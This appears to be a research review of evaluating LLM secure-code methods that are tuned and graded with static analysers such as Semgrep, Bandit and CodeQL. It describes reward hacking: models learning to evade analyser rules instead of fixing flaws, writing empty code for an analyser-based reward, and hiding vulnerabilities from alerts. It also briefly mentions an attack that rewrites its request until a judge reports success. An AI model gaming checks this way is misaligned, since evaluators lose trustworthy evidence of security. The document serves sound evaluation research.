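Training on an analyser's verdicts has a similar but weaker effect. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers a model's reward when its code passes the tests but triggers serious findings from Bandit. The model earns the same reward for removing a flaw as for writing it in a way that no Bandit rule matches. Training rarely eliminates every alert, so the analyser's sensitivity may fall without reaching zero. An attack that rewrites its request to a chatbot until a judge reports success similarly exploits the judge's false alarms.

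### Three benchmarks with separate checks

To measure the exaggeration, researchers need a check that wasn't used in the tuning. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues used one in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, published in November 2026. They tested the models Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer, much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

Their main method, Steering, runs Semgrep each time the model finishes a line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore any advice that contradicts the task. A second method, Comment, instead puts the warning in the code as a note that begins "I will avoid this issue". The researchers also tested PromSec and two versions of FDSP, one with Bandit and one with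 Semgrep. Their control was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without an analyser.

The three Python benchmarks differ in how well alerts match real flaws:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests. Many of its flaws have no pattern that a rule could match.
- BaxBench supplies 84 web applications, which the researchers attacked with its exploits.
- *RiskyPy* (2026) has 73 tasks in areas such as shell commands and file handling. Its creators kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a trial solution.

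RiskyPy has no security tests, so an LLM judge (GPT-5.1) decided whether each program worked and whether an attacker could exploit it. The published percentages convert into these counts for working programs before any guidance:

| Benchmark and model | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 5 of 89 | 1 of 13 | −0.02 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 12 of 227 | 3 of 53 | 0.00 |
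| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 9 of 215 | 3 of 132 | 0.02 |
| BaxBench, Qwen 14B | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 0.13 |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 17 of 41 | 8 of 26 | 0.11 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 22 of 68 | 35 of 98 | −0.03 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 24 of 30 | 16 of 23 | 0.10 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 85 of 105 | 54 of 76 | 0.10 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 90 of 96 | 99 of 115 | 0.08 |

The analysers could barely distinguish secure code from insecure code even before anyone tuned a method against them. They flagged almost nothing on SecEvalPlus and nearly everything on RiskyPy, the latter as expected from how RiskyPy's tasks were chosen.

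The RiskyPy results depend on the LLM judge, which Lunghi and colleagues compared with two experts on 50 randomly chosen programs. The judge agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%. On the 33 programs where the experts agreed, the judge agreed with them on 28. This makes the judge about as reliable as a third expert. The paper does not report agreement separately for guided and unguided programs, so the judge could be stricter on one group.

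### Twelve gains by one measure, two by the other

The next table shows how guidance changed the results on RiskyPy, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in the share of programs that worked and that neither analyser flagged. The second is the change in the share that worked and that the judge rated secure.

| Method | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
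| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |

All 12 comparisons show a statistically significant gain on the analysers' measure, but only two do on the judge's (Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both on DeepSeek). Seven of the 12 show a small, statistically non-significant loss on the judge's measure. The 12 exclude PromSec, which did not improve on either measure for any model.

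DeepSeek with Steering shows where the exaggeration came from. Three runs of 73 tasks make 219 programs:

| | Without guidance | With Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 211 | 180 |
| Working, and neither analyser flags it | 22 | 125 |
| Working, and judged secure | 115 | 141 |

Steering produced 103 more good programs than no guidance according to the analysers, but 26 more according to the judge. Lunghi and colleagues suggest that tuning against an analyser can make flaws less visible without fixing them. That probably happened in some cases, but the counts suggest that a drop in false positives was a larger cause of the gap. Without guidance, the analysers flagged 99 of the 115 secure programs (86%). With Steering, they flagged 55 working programs. Even if all 55 were secure, the false-positive rate would be only 39% (55 of 141 secure programs).

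Steering led the model to avoid patterns that trigger alerts, even in code that was already safe. The share of working programs that the analysers flagged fell by 59 percentage points. By the judge's labels, at least 37 of those points came from fewer false alarms, and at most 20 came from flaws that the analysers no longer caught. If the analysers' error rates had stayed the same, the real improvement in the code would have lowered the share by only about 2 points.

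A circular evaluation can exaggerate a gain even if the method hides no flaws. This is especially likely when the analyser raises many false alarms to begin with, because a model can avoid those without its output becoming any safer.

### When following the analyser breaks the program

BaxBench runs each application in a container and requires it to listen on the network address 0.0.0.0 so the tests can reach it from outside. Semgrep has a rule against this setting because it can expose a server more widely than the developer intended. The rule fired during Steering in 83 cases where the model had written a working application for the same task without guidance. The models removed the required setting in 79 of them, although the prompt included an instruction to put the task first.

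An application without this setting typically accepts connections only from inside its container, so both the functional tests and the exploits fail. For DeepSeek, Steering lowered the share of applications that Semgrep flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that the exploits broke from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted the exploits fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

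A human developer can ignore a warning they consider irrelevant, but a model that changes the code in response to a false alarm can break the program.

### SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec under tests

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) re-examined three methods that Dai and colleagues had also tested: PromSec, SVEN and SafeCoder. Only PromSec's original evaluation was strictly circular. PromSec rewrites its prompt until an analyser finds nothing, and its creators graded it partly with Bandit, the analyser that guides it on Python code. SVEN and SafeCoder learn from example programs, and their creators measured the results with CodeQL.

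Tessa and colleagues ran all three on Python tasks from CodeSecEval, which has unit tests for both function and security. The percentages are shares of all the programs that each method should have produced:

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL passes it | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit passes it | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| It passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
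| It does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| CodeQL's rate divided by the tests' rate | 11.4 | 21.6 | 7.4 |

The paper concludes that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. This ratio compares two different measures, because CodeQL checks only for security flaws, while the unit tests also require the program to work. A program that crashes but has no security flaw therefore counts as an overestimate, even though CodeQL's result was correct.

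The table allows a rough correction for programs that did not run correctly. Even if CodeQL passed all of them, programs that ran correctly and also passed CodeQL must make up at least 20.3% of SVEN's expected programs (66.3% minus 46.0%), compared with the 5.8% that passed the tests. The ratio between these shares is at least 3.5 for SVEN, 9.3 for SafeCoder and 2.9 for PromSec. Some of the remaining failures may also be functional. The gap is still large, but it only describes how secure the output is. The comparison leaves out the original models without the methods, so it does not measure how much the methods improved security.

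The abstract also states that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs do not work, but those percentages are shares of all expected outputs. Among the programs that CodeQL passed, 50% to 69% of SVEN's did not work, along with 44% to 57% of SafeCoder's and 59% to 61% of PromSec's. One task was to read data from a web request. PromSec's code treated the request as a different type of object and crashed, but CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure.

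PromSec's analyser scores and test results also moved in opposite directions. When Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in the prompts, for instance from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", the share of outputs that passed CodeQL rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, while the share that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. On PromSec's own benchmark, adding useless code to the input raised its score under Bandit from 88% to 98%. The paper attributes this to harder inputs causing more rounds of rewriting, which give PromSec more chances to pass the analyser.

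To avoid relying on one tool, Tessa and colleagues recommend counting a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests all pass it. This rule undercounts secure programs when the tools raise false alarms, since a single one is enough to reject a program. Three tools that each wrongly flag 10% of safe code would together reject 27% of it if their errors were independent. The count of secure programs can still be too high, because all the tools can miss the same flaw.

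The published results for this rule are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. All three are higher than the rates for passing the unit tests alone, which is impossible if the rule requires a program to pass the tests and everything else. The figures must therefore come from a different rule or contain an error.

### What analyser feedback achieves

An analyser that measures security poorly can still give useful advice. On DeepSeek, Semgrep's rule against "eval" interrupted Steering in 33 cases. In 21, an insecure program became secure by the benchmark's own check and kept working, and no working program broke in any of the 33. The rule against Python's standard XML parser led to 30 such repairs in 99 cases and broke two programs. The usual fix there is to swap in a safer parser, which requires few other changes. The Qwen models did much worse when a fix required restructuring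 the code. For "eval", the 72B model repaired 2 programs and broke 23.

Part of DeepSeek's gain did not need an analyser. Self-Refine raised the share of working, secure programs on RiskyPy by 11.0 points, nearly as much as Steering did (11.9). But Self-Refine used about 18 times as many output tokens as a single attempt, while Steering used less than twice as many.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested a similar loop on newer models. In each round, the model received up to three findings from Bandit and two other tools, and the software kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and reduced the findings. The comparison was with the best of four independent attempts, so that both approaches had the same number of calls to the model. The table shows the share of programs with a reported security issue on one benchmark, and the share that worked and resisted exploits on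 BaxBench:

| Model | Flagged, one attempt | Flagged, loop | Secure, one attempt | Secure, loop | Secure, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 13.8% | 58.5% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9% | 16.1% | 26.4% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8% | 15.4% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7% | 16.5% | 30.2% | 36.3% | 37.1% |

The loop removed about two-thirds of the flags on every model. Measured by exploits, its gains over a single attempt were 3 to 6 points, and only the gains on the two Gemma models exceeded the margin of error. The loop was not measurably better than the best of four attempts on any model. The analysers may still have contributed, since they were used with the visible tests to choose the best attempt.

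Kadam also compared 29 published security methods with a simple baseline, choosing the best of several attempts. Compared with this baseline, 23 of the methods triggered fewer alerts from CyberSecEval's detector, but only 6 had a higher share of programs that both worked and were secure on CWEval. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but the contrast between 23 and 6 fits the pattern on RiskyPy.

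### Grading with a different tool

The simplest remedy is to tune with one analyser and grade with another. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, feedback from Bandit produced notable improvements when Bandit graded the programs, but only modest ones when CodeQL did. Part of that difference may be because CodeQL flagged far fewer programs to begin with, leaving less room for improvement.

A second analyser helps only if its rules differ from the first's. Steering used only Semgrep, but the share of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs that Bandit flagged fell from 90.0% to 31.1%, exactly as Semgrep's did. The two tools share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks, such as "eval", pickle and certain shell commands. A paper that tuned with Semgrep and graded with Bandit would have reported the same 47-point gain. The second benchmark in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for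 Secure Code Generation* is also only partly independent, because it keeps CodeQL and adds SonarQube.

Tools with separate designs can still miss the same flaws. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) found that 74% of the changes that hid a flaw from CodeQL also hid it from an independently built analyser. They also conclude that an alert disappearing is weak evidence that the flaw was fixed.

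A second tool catches some flaws that the first one misses. In *Position* (2026), Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues describe code from SVEN that loads an untrusted login token with pickle. CodeQL stopped tracking the data in an error-handling block, but Bandit flagged the program. A second tool can also pass more programs than the first. With PromSec, CodeQL passed 98.5% of the programs, while Bandit, which PromSec uses as its guide, passed 80.7%.

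Tests and exploits run the program, so they differ more from an analyser than another analyser does. They can replace the analyser as the grader even if the method still uses the analyser for feedback.

### Functional tests and withheld checks

Functional tests on the same outputs expose programs that pass the analyser because they do nothing. Dai and colleagues found this problem in all four methods they tested. Tessa and colleagues cite a benchmark on which SVEN's security rate falls from 72% to 29% when the code must also work. Using functional tests in training can also prevent the problem. Kadam describes a model that learned to write empty code or comments when its reward depended only on an analyser's assessment of quality.

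Functional tests do not solve the whole problem. Steering's 47-point gain on RiskyPy counted only working programs, but it was still about four times the gain the judge found.

Another option is to withhold some of the analyser's rules from the tuning and use them only for grading. A method that has taught the model general caution should also reduce alerts from the withheld rules. But these rules mostly cover other types of flaw, so they cannot show whether the model fixed or hid the flaws it was tuned on. A random split could also leave the grading set with almost no alerts to count. Only 11 of the 225 Semgrep rules in Steering ever interrupted a model, and only six did so at least ten times for any one model.

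Grading with a different check for the same flaws, kept hidden during tuning, avoids both problems. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) tested four types of feedback this way. GPT-5.4-mini revised its code over five rounds, and the result was graded with CWEval's tests, which were hidden from all the feedback tools. Improvements from feedback based on attacks that had been run and verified carried over best to the hidden tests. Those from CodeQL's feedback carried over less well, and those from an LLM judge's hardly at all. Replacing the analyser with a judge as the source of feedback therefore does not remove the circularity, and a judge that grades the final programs should not also guide the revisions.

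### Fresh labels after tuning

Human labels are the most direct remedy, as long as reviewers label the final outputs of both systems. Labels from before the tuning apply to code that the method has since changed. If researchers use the new labels to adjust the method again, they need another set for the next evaluation.

The labelled sample must include programs that the analyser passes. After a loop has removed every alert, the analyser passes every program. Because its verdicts don't vary, PPI++ returns the result from the human labels alone, and the analyser saves no labelling.

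Reviewers also should not be able to tell which method produced a program. Comment's notes in the code would reveal this and might make the program seem safer than it is, so researchers should remove comments from both systems' code before reviewers label it. Asking reviewers about one named flaw per program, as Firouzi and Ghafari did, should produce more consistent labels than the open question, on which the two experts agreed only 66% of the time.
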